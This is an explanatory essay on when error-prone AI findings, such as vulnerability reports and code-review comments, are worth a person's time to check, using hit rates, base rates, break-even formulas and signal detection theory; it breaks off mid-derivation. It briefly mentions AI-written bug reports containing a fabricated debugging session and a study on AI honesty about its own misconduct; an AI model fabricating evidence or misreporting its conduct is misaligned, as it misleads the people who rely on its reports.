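# When Unreliable AI Findings Are Worth Checking: Hit Rate, Verification Cost and the Break-Even Point

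## Findings, hit rates and the cost of checking

A finding is a specific claim by an AI system that a person then has to check, such as that a program has a bug or that a hypothesis will hold up. AI systems generate findings cheaply and in bulk, and often most of them are wrong. This is a familiar problem for software maintainers such as OpenSSL, whose encryption code much of the internet relies on. OpenSSL received about nine security reports and enquiries a month in 2025. That has since risen to as many as 70, according to *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*, an Infosecurity Magazine article written from inside the project, which links the rise to AI tools. Over twelve months OpenSSL received a little over 400 vulnerability reports. Engineers had to spend time on all of them, though only 43 led to a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

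A source with that record may be worthless, but the engineer who receives a finding can test it before acting on it. She fixes the bug if it is there and discards the report if it isn't. The AI has only narrowed down where she looks.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) uses an extreme example to show how an AI that is usually wrong can still help people. Avery and Blake sort images into 1,000 possible classes. Alone, Avery gets 80% right and Blake 50%. The AI gets only 10% right, but it gives explanations that always let them tell whether its answers are correct. They accept the correct answers and classify the remaining images themselves. This raises Avery's expected accuracy to 82% (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80) and Blake's to 55% (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.50). The calculation assumes that the AI does no better on the images they find easy than on the ones they find hard. It also leaves out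 the time and effort of checking, which may make Avery's gain of two percentage points not worthwhile.

An AI can also be useful at a higher error rate when it lists suspected bugs than when it does a whole job. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models the second case, in which a worker hands a task to an AI, checks the result and redoes the task if they find an error.

$$\text{cost of delegating} = \text{cost of the AI} + \text{cost of checking} + \text{chance of a detected error} \times \text{cost of doing the task}$$

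If the AI answers correctly one time in seven and the worker catches every error, she still has to do six-sevenths of the work herself, on top of paying for the AI and spending time checking its answers. A wrong finding doesn't leave her with a task to do, because she can just delete the report.

### Claims that a person can check

All of this depends on being able to check a finding with less effort than looking for the problem unaided. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) uses a similar test, which is whether verification is easier than solving the problem oneself. Running code takes less effort than writing it, and clicking on a web address shows at once whether the page exists.

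Fok and Weld's clearest example is a maze. If an AI draws a route from entrance to exit, a person can check it by tracing the line, which is much quicker than searching the maze. If the AI only says "yes, there is a route", the person has to solve the maze, trust the answer blindly or ignore it. A drawn route that runs through a wall is wrong, but another route may exist. Similarly, dismissing a bug report about one function doesn't show that the function is sound, and a function that no report mentions may still have a flaw.

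A check that works for one claim may not work for a slightly different one. Suppose the AI claims that one of three exits has the shortest route, and draws only that route. The drawing proves that the exit is reachable but shows almost nothing about the other two. Fok and Weld conjecture that it would be little help in checking the claim, whereas drawing the shortest routes to all three exits would let the person compare them. By the same reasoning, an engineer who can easily confirm that a flaw exists may have no quick way to confirm that it is the worst one in the program.

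Some claims take as much work to check as to produce. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay on tasks that are easier to check than to solve, gives the sum of two 900-digit numbers as a counterexample, because checking the answer usually means redoing the addition. Other claims take longer to check than to make. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

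Vagueness can also raise an AI's hit rate without making its findings more useful. "There is a security flaw somewhere in this program" is very likely true of any large program, so an AI that repeated it everywhere would hardly ever be wrong. But checking the claim would mean searching the whole program, which the engineer would have had to do without the AI. To be useful, a finding has to give a location in the code, and preferably a way to trigger the failure.

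When a finding can't be checked, the receiver has to take the AI's word for it, and the AI's error rate matters in full. Fok and Weld tabulated 29 experimental tasks in which people made decisions with advice and explanations from an AI. In five of them the explanation let the person verify the advice, and in all five the person and the AI together beat either one alone. Three of the other 24 showed a similar gain, but advice without the explanations had produced it too. Fok and Weld sorted the tasks themselves after the results were known, and the tasks differ in many other ways, so the table is only suggestive, though the difference is large. An AI's reports of its own misconduct are an awkward case. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* that honesty matters most where humans cannot verify the answer themselves.

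People can sometimes make a claim checkable by preparing for it. A programmer who has written good test cases can judge a proposed solution in seconds instead of reading it line by line. A report can also include its own demonstration, though someone has to run it. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, examines an AI-written report in which the function said to be at fault did not exist, the crash did not happen, and the debugging session was made up. He says fabricated reports like this have since become rare at curl. The reports he gets now are "polished, professional, often wrong about security", and they take longer to read.

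### A program with 1,000 functions

Suppose a program has 1,000 functions, each a self-contained piece of code, and 10 of them have a flaw. An AI examines every function and reports 8 of the 10 flawed ones. It also wrongly reports 5% of the 990 sound ones, or 49.5 on average, so the engineer receives about 58 findings.

| | Flawed | Sound | All functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 8 | 49.5 | 57.5 |
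| Not reported | 2 | 940.5 | 942.5 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of items the AI could have reported that are real problems, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%. Recall is the share of real problems that the AI reports, here 8 in 10, or 80%. The false alarm rate is the share of sound items that it wrongly reports, here 5% of 990, or 49.5 items. The hit rate is the share of findings that are real, here 8 out of 57.5, or about 14%.

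So an AI that wrongly flags only one sound function in twenty produces a list on which 86% of the findings are false. The 5% and the 86% describe the same 49.5 mistakes. Dividing them by the 990 sound functions gives the false alarm rate, and dividing them by the 57.5 findings gives the share of findings that are false. Sound functions outnumber flawed ones by 99 to 1, and a small slice of a very large group is bigger than most of a tiny one. Bayes' theorem puts the same calculation in one line:

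$$\text{hit rate} = \frac{\text{recall} \times \text{base rate}}{\text{recall} \times \text{base rate} + \text{false alarm rate} \times (1 - \text{base rate})} = \frac{0.80 \times 0.01}{0.80 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} \approx 0.14$$

*Bayesian versus diagnostic information in physician-patient communication* notes that many people assume a positive medical test makes the disease highly probable, and that physicians often fail to work out the correct probability for a mammogram. In the classic version of that problem, which *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* adapts from a study by Eddy, 1% of the women have breast cancer. The mammogram is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. A woman with a positive result therefore has a 7.8% chance of having the disease.

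A test's hit rate depends on the base rate in the population being tested, so the same test can do well in one population and badly in another. *Doctor, what does my positive test mean?* describes a prenatal screening test for chromosomal abnormalities, which are present in about 1 in 1,000 pregnancies at age 20 and 1 in 38 at age 42. The test's hit rate is 2% in the younger group and 34% in the older one. The same AI bug-finder should likewise have a lower hit rate on code that other people have already searched thoroughly.

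Colquhoun (2014), in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, uses the same rates as the 1,000-function program for a hypothetical screening test for mild cognitive impairment. Screening 10,000 people yields 575 positive results, of which 80 (14%) are real. He calls the test "clearly useless", which is fair for a test whose result someone might take as a diagnosis, for a condition that he says has no useful treatment. In the program, an engineer can check each finding before acting on it and can fix a confirmed flaw, so a bug-finder with the same hit rate can still be decent.

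Before counting hits, someone also has to decide what qualifies as one. A report may describe a genuine bug that has no bearing on security, or a problem the maintainers already know about. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), who trained an automated code reviewer at OpenAI, point out in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that even a correct comment can do more harm than good, for instance when it flags a typo in someone's private research notebook. In the 1,000-function program, a finding is real if the function has a flaw worth fixing, and every such flaw is worth the same.

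### What a check costs

Verification cost is the time a person takes to decide whether a finding is real, or the price of that time. Suppose the engineer needs 2 hours to confirm a real finding and half an hour to dismiss a false one. Her time costs $100 an hour, so confirming a real finding costs $200 and dismissing a false one costs $50. A confirmed flaw is worth $1,000. Suppose also that she never misjudges a finding and that a false one does no harm beyond the half hour spent dismissing it.

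The half hour is the most debatable of these figures. It suits a finding that fails the first test, such as a report about a function that doesn't exist. At OpenSSL, according to the Infosecurity Magazine article, a false report takes about as much expert attention as a real one and sometimes more, because proving that nobody can exploit a weakness is often harder than confirming that somebody can. Stenberg puts the work at hours to days per issue and says that better reports take longer. For a heavily audited project, the example would need a longer dismissal time.

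The cost of checking also depends on how deep the check has to go. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, initial effort catches the obvious errors, and further effort means recomputing results independently or calling in a specialist. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on discovery through AI, offers a stylised formula in which the cost rises at least in proportion to the length of what is being checked, and possibly faster. If it rose with the square of the length, a proof twice as long would take four times the work to check. The same work may also be repeated. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) observes that an author structures an argument once, while every later reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it. Similarly, if three teams check a bug report separately, the work is done three times.

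These hours are scarce even for well-funded companies. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives security researchers access to its most advanced models for finding vulnerabilities. On October 8, 2026, the company said it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). It described itself as "bottlenecked" on the human capacity to validate them, so a cheaper AI would only add to the backlog. *NOVA*'s theoretical analysis also finds that when verifying costs far more than generating, the pace of discovery depends mainly on how much people can verify.

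The engineer with 58 findings therefore has two decisions to make. One is whether the next finding is worth checking. The AI has already run, so this decision depends on the chance that the finding is real, the cost of checking it and the value of a confirmed flaw. Trębacz and colleagues address this decision by weighing the expected benefit of a bug report against the cost of verifying it and the damage from a false alarm. The break-even hit rate is the hit rate at which the two sides are equal.

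The other decision is whether to use the AI at all. That depends on the price of running it, the two flaws it missed and what else the engineer could have done with her hours. The answer can differ from the answer about checking. Every finding on the list might be worth checking even though a different method would have found more flaws in the same hours. Or the average finding might not be worth checking, but the AI could still be worth using if there were a quick way to pick out the better findings.

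## The break-even hit rate

The engineer has to decide whether to check a report. Let p be the chance that the reported flaw is real, which on an unsorted list is the hit rate. Let V be the value of a confirmed flaw and c the cost of checking. Let F be any damage a false finding does beyond the time it takes up, such as wearing down her trust in the tool.

$$\text{value of checking} = pV - c - (1-p)F$$

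Checking pays when this is above zero. Setting it to zero and solving for p gives the break-even hit rate:

$$p^* = \frac{c + F}{V + F}$$

If false findings do no further damage, p* is c/V. If a real finding is worth ten checks, for example, one finding in ten must be real for checking to break even. OpenSSL's hit rate was about one in ten, and false reports took roughly as long to check as real ones, so checking them all was worthwhile if a CVE was worth at least nine or ten checks to the project.

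The break-even hit rate, p*, rises quickly if false findings do harm beyond the verification cost. If a false finding does as much harm as a real one does good, p* is above 50% even when the verification cost is close to zero.

Before AI code review existed, Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* derived a threshold of this kind for software that acts without being asked. His example, LookOut, read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. He assigned a utility to each of the four combinations of the program acting or not and the user wanting help or not. The threshold is the probability at which acting and not acting have the same expected utility. The same method gives the p* above for findings, since checking a false one loses c + F and checking a real one gains V − c. V is therefore the difference in value between checking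 a real finding and ignoring it, before subtracting c. Even a serious flaw has a low V if a colleague would have caught it next week anyway.

### When real and false findings take different times

In the running example it takes 2 hours to confirm a real finding and half an hour to dismiss a false one, so the expected cost of a check depends on the hit rate itself. Write tT and tF for the two times and w for the engineer's hourly wage, and set F to zero. At break-even,

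$$pV = w\left[p\,t_T + (1-p)\,t_F\right]$$

and solving for p gives

$$p^* = \frac{w\,t_F}{V - w(t_T - t_F)} = \frac{50}{1{,}000 - 150} \approx 5.9\%$$

The break-even rate can also be found without algebra. A real finding is worth $1,000 and costs $200 to confirm, and the remaining $800 pays for sixteen dismissals at $50 each. The engineer therefore breaks even when one finding in seventeen is real. On her list, about one in seven is. Checking everything earns her $6,400 on the eight flaws and costs her $2,475 on the false findings, a net gain of $3,925, or about $68 per finding.

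The break-even rate is very sensitive to some of these figures. Each row below changes one of them and leaves the rest alone.

| Change to the example | Break-even hit rate |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9% |
| A false finding takes 2 hours to dismiss | 20% |
| A false finding does a further $100 of damage | 15.8% |
| A flaw is worth $10,000 | 0.5% |
| A flaw is worth $300 | 33% |
| A flaw is worth $200 or less | none |

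Her list has a hit rate of 14%, so it wouldn't be worth checking under the conditions in either the second or the third row. Checking it stops being worthwhile once dismissing a false finding takes about an hour and twenty minutes, or once each false finding does about $79 of further damage. In the last row, confirming a flaw costs at least as much as finding it is worth, so even an AI that was always right wouldn't help.

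### Findings per hour

Hours are often what an engineer is short of, and then the useful figure is how many real flaws she confirms in each hour of checking:

$$\text{real findings per hour} = \frac{p}{p\,t_T + (1-p)\,t_F}$$

Her list takes 40.75 hours to work through and contains eight real flaws, so she confirms about 0.2 flaws an hour. The formula doesn't include V, so she can compare the list with another way of finding similar flaws without estimating their value.

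Suppose that she finds and confirms one flaw every 20 hours by reading the code without the AI. The list matches that pace at a hit rate of 2.7%, but it is worth checking only if its hit rate also reaches 5.9%, the break-even rate in money. At a hit rate of 4%, for instance, the list would give her one flaw every 14 hours, which is faster than searching unaided. But 14 hours of her time cost $1,400, and the flaw is worth $1,000. She would do better to skip both the list and the unaided search and spend the time on work that is worth her wage.

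For a more skilled engineer, matching unaided search can require a higher hit rate than breaking even does. If she finds one flaw every 4 hours on her own, the list needs a 20% hit rate to match that. At 14%, the flaws it yields are still worth more than the time spent checking, but she would find more per hour by searching on her own.

Ecologists use the same reasoning for predators. In an example from the University of Vermont, a lion hunting in the rainy season can expect 6.7 kg of food an hour from a zebra it has come across, 5.5 from a warthog, and 5.6 from continuing to search for wildebeest. It should therefore take the zebra but pass up the warthog. Stephens (1990) sets out the general version, the prey model, in *Foraging Theory*. The model ranks types of prey by energy gained per unit of handling time. Whether a predator should take a given type depends on that type's rank and on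 how often the predator meets better ones, not on how common that type is. Likewise, a large backlog of poor findings is not a reason to check them.

A high hit rate doesn't guarantee that a tool beats unaided search. In *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022) had students look for vulnerabilities in OpenMRS, a medical records system with almost four million lines of code, and compared how many they found per hour with different methods. Students who probed the running program by hand, following their own experience, found 2.22 an hour. Students using static analysis tools, which scan source code for suspicious patterns, found 1.17, although the researchers judged 98% of those tools' alerts to be real. Testing by hand from a written plan found 0.69, and using tools that attack the running program automatically found 0.55.

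These were conventional scanners, and each average is based on only twelve reports. Experience also matters a great deal, because the researchers put their own rate with the static tools at 18 to 32 an hour. Each method found vulnerabilities that the others missed, so a team with enough time might want to use several.

### OpenAI's automated code reviewer

In December 2025 Trębacz and colleagues published an account of OpenAI's reviewer, which comments on proposed code changes. They wanted it to make the comments that score highest on the same formula, pV − c − (1−p)F. In their version, V is the cost that a correct comment saves, c is the cost of having a person verify it, and F is the cost of a false alarm. They call their own balance "an opinionated guess" and didn't publish values for any of the terms, so outsiders can't calculate OpenAI's break-even rate.

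They chose a higher hit rate, which they call precision, and accepted slightly lower recall, because engineers bypass a slow or noisy tool and it then catches nothing. In terms of the formula, they thought F was large. They made the opposite choice for the automated checks they use when training models to write code. Those checks can be over-sensitive because the priority is to catch as many mistakes as possible and no engineer has to read each alarm.

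Engineers can instruct an AI code reviewer to report anything from only the most critical and certain problems to as many findings as possible. Within one model, catching more real problems usually makes the findings less accurate overall. With a default prompt and only the changed lines, GPT-5 found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. Giving the reviewer access to the whole repository and letting it run code helped it catch more real problems and made its findings more accurate.

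OpenAI used the reviewer on every proposed change in its internal repositories, and by October 2025 it was also handling more than 100,000 outside changes a day. Authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. It commented on 36% of the changes that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote alone, and 46% of those comments led to a code change, compared with 53% of comments on human-written changes. More than 80% of reactions to its comments were positive.

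The 52.7% figure can differ from the hit rate because an author can ignore a correct comment or act on a wrong one. In her talk on the project, Trębacz said she had several times thought a comment on her own code was wrong, then found after an hour of digging that it was right. A less patient author would have moved on, and the comment would have counted as a failure. The experienced engineers OpenAI hired to grade comments also found it hard to judge comments on code they didn't maintain. Trębacz warned of "over biasing towards what we can measure".

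Research on other reviewers shows how much such figures can differ from the hit rate. In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) examined 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers on public Python projects. Developers marked 72.9% of the comments from GitHub's Copilot as resolved, compared with 67.2% of those from Cursor and 54.8% of those from Codex. The researchers then read 470 discussions under unresolved comments. In 114 of them, the developer had accepted the comment but never marked it as resolved. In another 112, the developer explained that the code was meant to work that way, and in only 67 did the developer reject the comment as incorrect. These discussions cover only comments that somebody answered, and more than nine in ten unresolved comments got no reply.

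Errors in the other direction are possible too. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, describes a reviewer who complains that a function accepts the quantity −3. The programmer reformats the line, which makes the comment look out of date but fixes nothing. A later version rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero. The next version rejects both, and the one after that accepts zero again. Alenezi built artificial histories like this one and tested a rule that treats a comment as resolved once the lines it refers to have changed. When the problem was still present, the rule classified it as resolved nearly three-quarters of the time. Alenezi designed the histories to expose this error, so they don't show how common it is in real projects.

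OpenAI's measure is better than counting closed threads because it shows that somebody changed the code in response to the comment. It leaves out how long the author spent on the comment, how much harm the problem would have done and what the reviewer missed. The gap between 46% and 53% is also hard to interpret, because the comments may be less accurate on AI-written code or authors may take less trouble over code they didn't write. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets of changes differ, and conclude that the reviewer works about equally well on both.

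The share of comments that people act on may matter more for the break-even calculation than the share that are correct, because a valid comment that nobody acts on takes up the reader's time and fixes nothing. In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025), 60% of valid comments by human reviewers led to a code change, compared with 0.9% to 19.2% of valid comments by AI tools, depending on the tool.

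### One find that pays for hundreds

In the 1,000-function program, every flaw is worth the same. Suppose instead that only one finding in 500 is real, but that it is worth $100,000. Checking 500 findings costs about $25,000, so the engineer gains about $75,000 on average with a hit rate of 0.2%. She would break even at a hit rate of about one in 2,000. When real findings differ in value, the formula still works if V is their average value, and one very valuable finding can raise that average.

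Her results may never match the average. If each finding has a 1 in 500 chance of being real, she has a 37% chance of finding nothing after checking 500 of them, which takes 250 hours. To be 95% sure of at least one real finding, she has to check about 1,500. After 500 failures, she can't easily tell whether she has been unlucky or has a much worse source. A source with a hit rate of 1 in 5,000, which would lose money, produces 500 failures in a row 90% of the time.

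Stephens raises a similar objection to foraging models based only on average gains. Two feeding options may yield 10 joules a minute on average, one fairly steadily and the other with large swings. A model that maximises the average rate treats them as equal, but yellow-eyed juncos, which are small birds, preferred the steady option when they were getting enough food and the variable one when they weren't. This makes sense if a bird is trying to avoid falling short of what it needs to survive.

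People who check findings differ in the same way. A large company can check thousands of findings, enough for its results to settle near the average. A volunteer with five hours a week would need about a year to check 500, and could reasonably prefer a source of smaller, more frequent finds.

Skewed values also change which findings to check first. A finding with a 50% chance of being a $400 flaw is worth $75 to check, while one with a 5% chance of being a $20,000 flaw is worth more than $900. An AI that sorts its list by confidence alone would wrongly put the first finding ahead of the second.

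### True but trivial findings

A tool can also have a high hit rate when most of what it finds matters little. The static tools that Elder and colleagues tested found 823 vulnerabilities in OpenMRS, but the researchers classed 142 of them, or 17%, as more severe. People testing the program by hand found 185, of which 165 were more severe. The tools' own severity ratings weren't much help, since they rated 233 weaknesses of one type as high severity or worse and the researchers decided that each posed little risk.

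Suppose a severe vulnerability is worth $1,000 and a minor one $100, and that checking takes as long as in the running example. The average real finding from the static tools is then worth about $255 and costs $200 to confirm. With a 98% hit rate, the engineer gains about $53 per finding, less than the $68 per finding she gains from the AI, whose findings are 86% false. She also spends nearly three times as long checking each finding from the static tools.

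She could deal with this by counting only severe vulnerabilities as real, which would cut the static tools' hit rate to about 17%, or by leaving the hit rate at 98% and lowering V. Either works as long as she doesn't combine the hit rate from the broad definition with the value from the narrow one.

### When nobody knows what a finding is worth

For many findings nobody can put a figure on V. What is it worth to fix a flaw that attackers may never discover, or to confirm a hypothesis that may lead nowhere? The engineer can turn the formula round and ask how much a real finding would have to be worth for the checking to pay:

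$$V^* = w\,t_T + w\,t_F \times \frac{1-p}{p}$$

For her list this comes to about $509, so she only needs to know whether a flaw is worth more than that.

US government agencies face the same problem with regulations whose benefits are hard to measure. According to *Uneasy Case for Breakeven Analysis*, the Office of Management and Budget strongly recommends that they report the break-even value. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein suggests narrowing down an unknown benefit by comparing it with known ones. The official value of a statistical life, $9 million at the time, might serve as an upper limit for harms short of death. An engineer could use the cost of her company's worst breach as an upper limit, and what the company last paid an outside tester per flaw as a rough guide.

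Limits like these settle the question only if both fall on the same side of the break-even value. If a flaw might be worth anything from $100 to $100,000, knowing that the break-even value is $509 doesn't help. She can still compare how many flaws she finds per hour by checking the AI's findings and by searching unaided, provided both methods turn up the same sort of flaw. She would then know which method to use, but not whether to look for flaws at all.

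### The average finding and the next one

Checking a whole list can be profitable even if many of its findings aren't worth checking. Suppose the engineer can split her 57.5 findings at a glance into a pile of 20, of which 7 are real, and a pile of 37.5, of which 1 is real. Checking the first pile earns her $4,950, and checking the second loses her $1,025. If she knew only the overall hit rate of 14%, she would check both and give up a fifth of what she would gain from checking the first alone. The second pile also takes about 20 hours to yield its one flaw, so checking it is no better than searching unaided.

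One of the scanners that Elder and colleagues ran had this problem on a large scale. Only 9% of its 2,862 alerts were real, but a single rule had produced 2,537 of the alerts and was right about 2% of the time. Without that rule, the scanner's hit rate was roughly two-thirds. The 265 real alerts also pointed to fewer than 15 separate vulnerabilities, so after the first few, another real alert was usually worth nothing.

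In what Stephens calls the patch model of foraging theory, a bird should leave a feeding spot when its rate of gain there falls to the average for the whole habitat, including travel time. Similarly, an engineer who checks the most promising findings first should stop when the next ones would yield less per hour than her best alternative. By then, the average hit rate for the findings she has checked will be well above the break-even rate.

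A published hit rate is weak evidence of a tool's reporting threshold. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) illustrates this with police searches. In its example, each white driver has either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and each black driver has either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers search anyone whose chance is at least 10%. Their searches succeed 75% of the time for white drivers and 50% for black drivers, although they apply the same threshold to everyone. The success rates depend on how likely the searched drivers are to carry contraband, and here all of those drivers are well above the threshold.

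So even if 52.7% were the true hit rate of OpenAI's reviewer, it wouldn't show whether the reviewer was withholding comments that were worth checking. It might be withholding thousands of comments with a 30% chance of being right, or hardly any. To find out, OpenAI would have to show engineers some of the comments that fell just below its cutoff and count how many were correct.

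## Prior odds, error costs and the threshold for reporting

The engineer's list of 58 findings was worth checking because 14% of them were real and she needed only 5.9% to break even. That 14% depended on how many flaws the program had. The odds form of Bayes' theorem shows this most clearly.

Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. If 10 functions in 1,000 have a flaw, the prior odds that a given function is flawed are 10 to 990, or 1 to 99. A report from the AI multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier a report is when the flaw is real than when it is not:

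$$\frac{\text{hit rate}}{1-\text{hit rate}} = \frac{\text{base rate}}{1-\text{base rate}} \times \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{false alarm rate}}$$

The AI reports 80% of flawed functions and 5% of sound ones, so its likelihood ratio is 16. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 99 by 16 gives odds of 16 to 99 that a finding is real, which is a hit rate of 14%.

Now suppose the engineer runs the same AI on a program with only one flawed function in 1,000. The odds that a reported function is flawed are 16 to 999, a hit rate of 1.6%. Her list is almost as long as before, at about 51 findings, but on average it has less than one real flaw. She would lose about $1,860 by checking the whole list.

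In odds, her break-even rate is 1 to 16, because a real finding pays for sixteen dismissals. An AI with a likelihood ratio of 16 gets there when the prior odds are 1 to 256, or about four flawed functions in 1,000. (It is a coincidence that 16 turns up twice.)

### Intrusion alarms

The problem is much worse when the thing to be found is very rare. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson imagined a computer installation with a couple of dozen users that writes a million log records a day. Two break-ins are attempted each day, and each leaves traces in about ten records, so the base rate is about 20 records in a million.

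The installation has about 100,000 events a day, counting ten records as one event, and about two of them are intrusions. Suppose a detector catches 70% of intrusions and raises a false alarm on only 1 in 100,000 harmless events. Its likelihood ratio is 70,000, but only 58% of its alarms are real. Perfect recall would raise that to about 66%. If the false alarm rate were 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real even with perfect recall, and the security officer would get 100 false alarms for every two real ones.

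Axelsson concluded that false alarms, more than missed intrusions, limit how useful a detector can be. Raising recall from 70% to 100% multiplies the likelihood ratio by 1.4, while cutting the false alarm rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 multiplies it by 100. He compared published tests with his target and found that several detectors had false alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high, though a few came close. He assumed the base rate because figures on real intrusions were hard to get. He expected the rate to fall, because faster computers write more log records and he doubted that intrusions would increase as quickly.

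Axelsson set a stricter target than breaking even. He wanted at least half of the alarms to be real, because he believed that an officer who kept seeing false ones would stop checking. Checking 102 alarms a day to find two real ones might be worth the time if a successful break-in did enough damage. But at five minutes each, the checks would take eight and a half hours, and Axelsson's installation has one security officer, who probably has other duties.

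### Research findings

Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, applied the same arithmetic to science. A study takes the place of the AI, and a statistically significant result takes the place of a report. Ioannidis writes R for the prior odds, the ratio of true to false hypotheses among those that a field tests. A study's power, 1 − β, is its chance of detecting a real effect, so it corresponds to recall. The significance level α, usually 5%, is the false alarm rate. Without bias,

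$$\text{share of claimed findings that are true} = \frac{(1-\beta)R}{(1-\beta)R + \alpha}$$

In odds form, this is R multiplied by the likelihood ratio, (1 − β)/α. A study with 80% power and α = 0.05 has a likelihood ratio of 16, the same as the engineer's AI.

"Why Most Published Research Findings Are False" gives an example in which researchers test 100,000 gene variants for a link with schizophrenia. About ten of the variants are truly linked, so the prior odds, R, are 1 in 10,000. With 60% power and a 5% significance threshold, the likelihood ratio is 12, so about 12 in 10,000 of the claimed links are true. The study would pick up six of the ten real variants and about 5,000 false ones.

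Bias makes this worse by lowering the likelihood ratio. If flexible analysis and selective reporting turn 10% of the results that should have been negative into positive ones, the ratio drops from 12 to about 4.4. Repetition can also lower it. If ten teams run the study and a positive result from any of them counts as a finding, his formula gives a ratio of about 2.5, although the figure he prints is lower. Similarly, someone who ran an AI ten times over the same code and pooled all its reports would collect false findings faster than real ones, unless the AI made the same mistakes every time.

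The paper's title has drawn a lot of criticism. Goodman and Greenland (2007) agreed that there are more false claims than many people suspect. But they called the proof partly circular, arguing that under the model no study can provide more than modest evidence. Ioannidis (2007) replied that his formula works with any significance level and that in his own examples the probability that a finding is true ranges from 0.1% to 85%.

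Ioannidis's formula also assumes that an effect either exists at one fixed size or doesn't exist. Neves, Tan and Amaral (2022), in *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?*, tested this assumption by simulating fields in which effects come in all sizes and counting an effect as true if it was big enough to matter. For a large randomised trial with even prior odds and little bias, Ioannidis calculated that 85% of positive findings would be true, and their simulations gave 76% to 85%, depending on the distribution of effect sizes. For a large exploratory study with prior odds of 1 to 10, his figure was 20% and theirs ranged from 17% to 20%. The formula is therefore fairly accurate even when effects vary in size. Whether most findings in a particular field are false still depends on its prior odds and its bias, and critics think Ioannidis was too pessimistic about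 both.

### One tool, several hit rates

The hit rate depends heavily on the setting, so quoting it for a tool without describing the setting can be misleading. In *Multi-Agent Code Verification via Information Theory*, Rajan (2025) tested a code checker that combines four programs, each looking for a different kind of problem, on 99 short code samples, 71 of them buggy. The checker flagged 54 of the buggy samples and 14 of the 28 sound ones, for a hit rate of 79%.

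That looks far better than the engineer's 14%, but flagging every sample would have given a hit rate of 72%. Rajan's checker flags 76% of buggy samples and 50% of sound ones, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5. At those rates, it would flag about 8 buggy functions and 495 sound ones in the engineer's program, for a hit rate of 1.5%. Rajan also ran it on 300 code changes written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it flagged 72% of them. Its hit rate there is unknown because nobody had verified which changes were buggy.

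Fixing the flaws that a tool finds also lowers the prior odds for later searches of the same code. Once the engineer has fixed the eight flaws on her list, only two are left in 1,000 functions. A second AI with the same recall and false alarm rate would then have a hit rate of 3.1%, and she would lose about $1,200 by checking its list. Running the first AI again would probably be worse, since the two remaining flaws are the ones it missed. She can avoid some of this waste by keeping a record of the findings she has dismissed and by running the AI on new code that nobody has searched. A tool's hit rate may therefore fall over a year because its users have fixed most of what it can find, even if the tool is no worse than it was.

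### Signal detection theory

So far the AI has either reported a function or not reported it. In practice it has stronger evidence for some flaws than for others, and someone has to choose how much evidence is enough to report one. Signal detection theory, which grew out of radar research and which psychologists later adopted, deals with this choice.

*Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) uses facial expressions to explain the threshold. Angry people tend to scowl more than others, but people who are concentrating hard may scowl too. A graph of how often each intensity of scowl occurs would have two overlapping humps, one for angry faces and one for the rest. An observer picks an intensity, called the criterion, and treats any face above it as angry. Wherever she sets it, she will mistake some concentrating people for angry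 ones and miss some people who are angry.

For the AI, the horizontal axis is the strength of the evidence that a function has a flaw. One hump represents the sound functions and the other the flawed ones. Discriminability, written d′ ("dee-prime"), is the distance between the two peaks, measured in standard deviations. If both humps are normal curves of the same width, recall of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5% correspond to a d′ of about 2.5. Rajan's checker has a d′ of about 0.7, so its humps overlap heavily.

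Moving the criterion changes recall and the false alarm rate together but does not change d′. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false alarm rate for every possible criterion. It starts at the corner where the AI reports nothing and ends at the corner where it reports everything. Axelsson illustrates the second corner with someone who calls everything with a large red nose a clown, and so identifies every clown but also mistakes Rudolph the reindeer for one.

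A straight line between the two corners represents guessing. Reporting items at random gives a point on this line, so a useful detector has to lie above it. An early version of Rajan's checker lay below it, flagging 75% of buggy samples and 80% of sound ones. Changes to the severity ratings and weights then cut the false alarm rate to 50% at about the same recall. A stricter criterion alone would have lowered recall too, so the changes made the checker better at telling buggy samples from sound ones.

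### Where to put the cut-off

The best reporting threshold follows from the break-even rule. Let G be the net gain from checking a real finding, which is $1,000 less $200, or $800 in the example. Let L be the net cost of checking a false one, here $50. A finding with probability p of being real is worth passing on when

$$pG > (1-p)L, \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{L}{G}$$

By Bayes' rule the left-hand side is the prior odds times the likelihood ratio of the evidence. Writing π for the base rate, the AI should report a function when

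$$\text{likelihood ratio} > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} \times \frac{L}{G}$$

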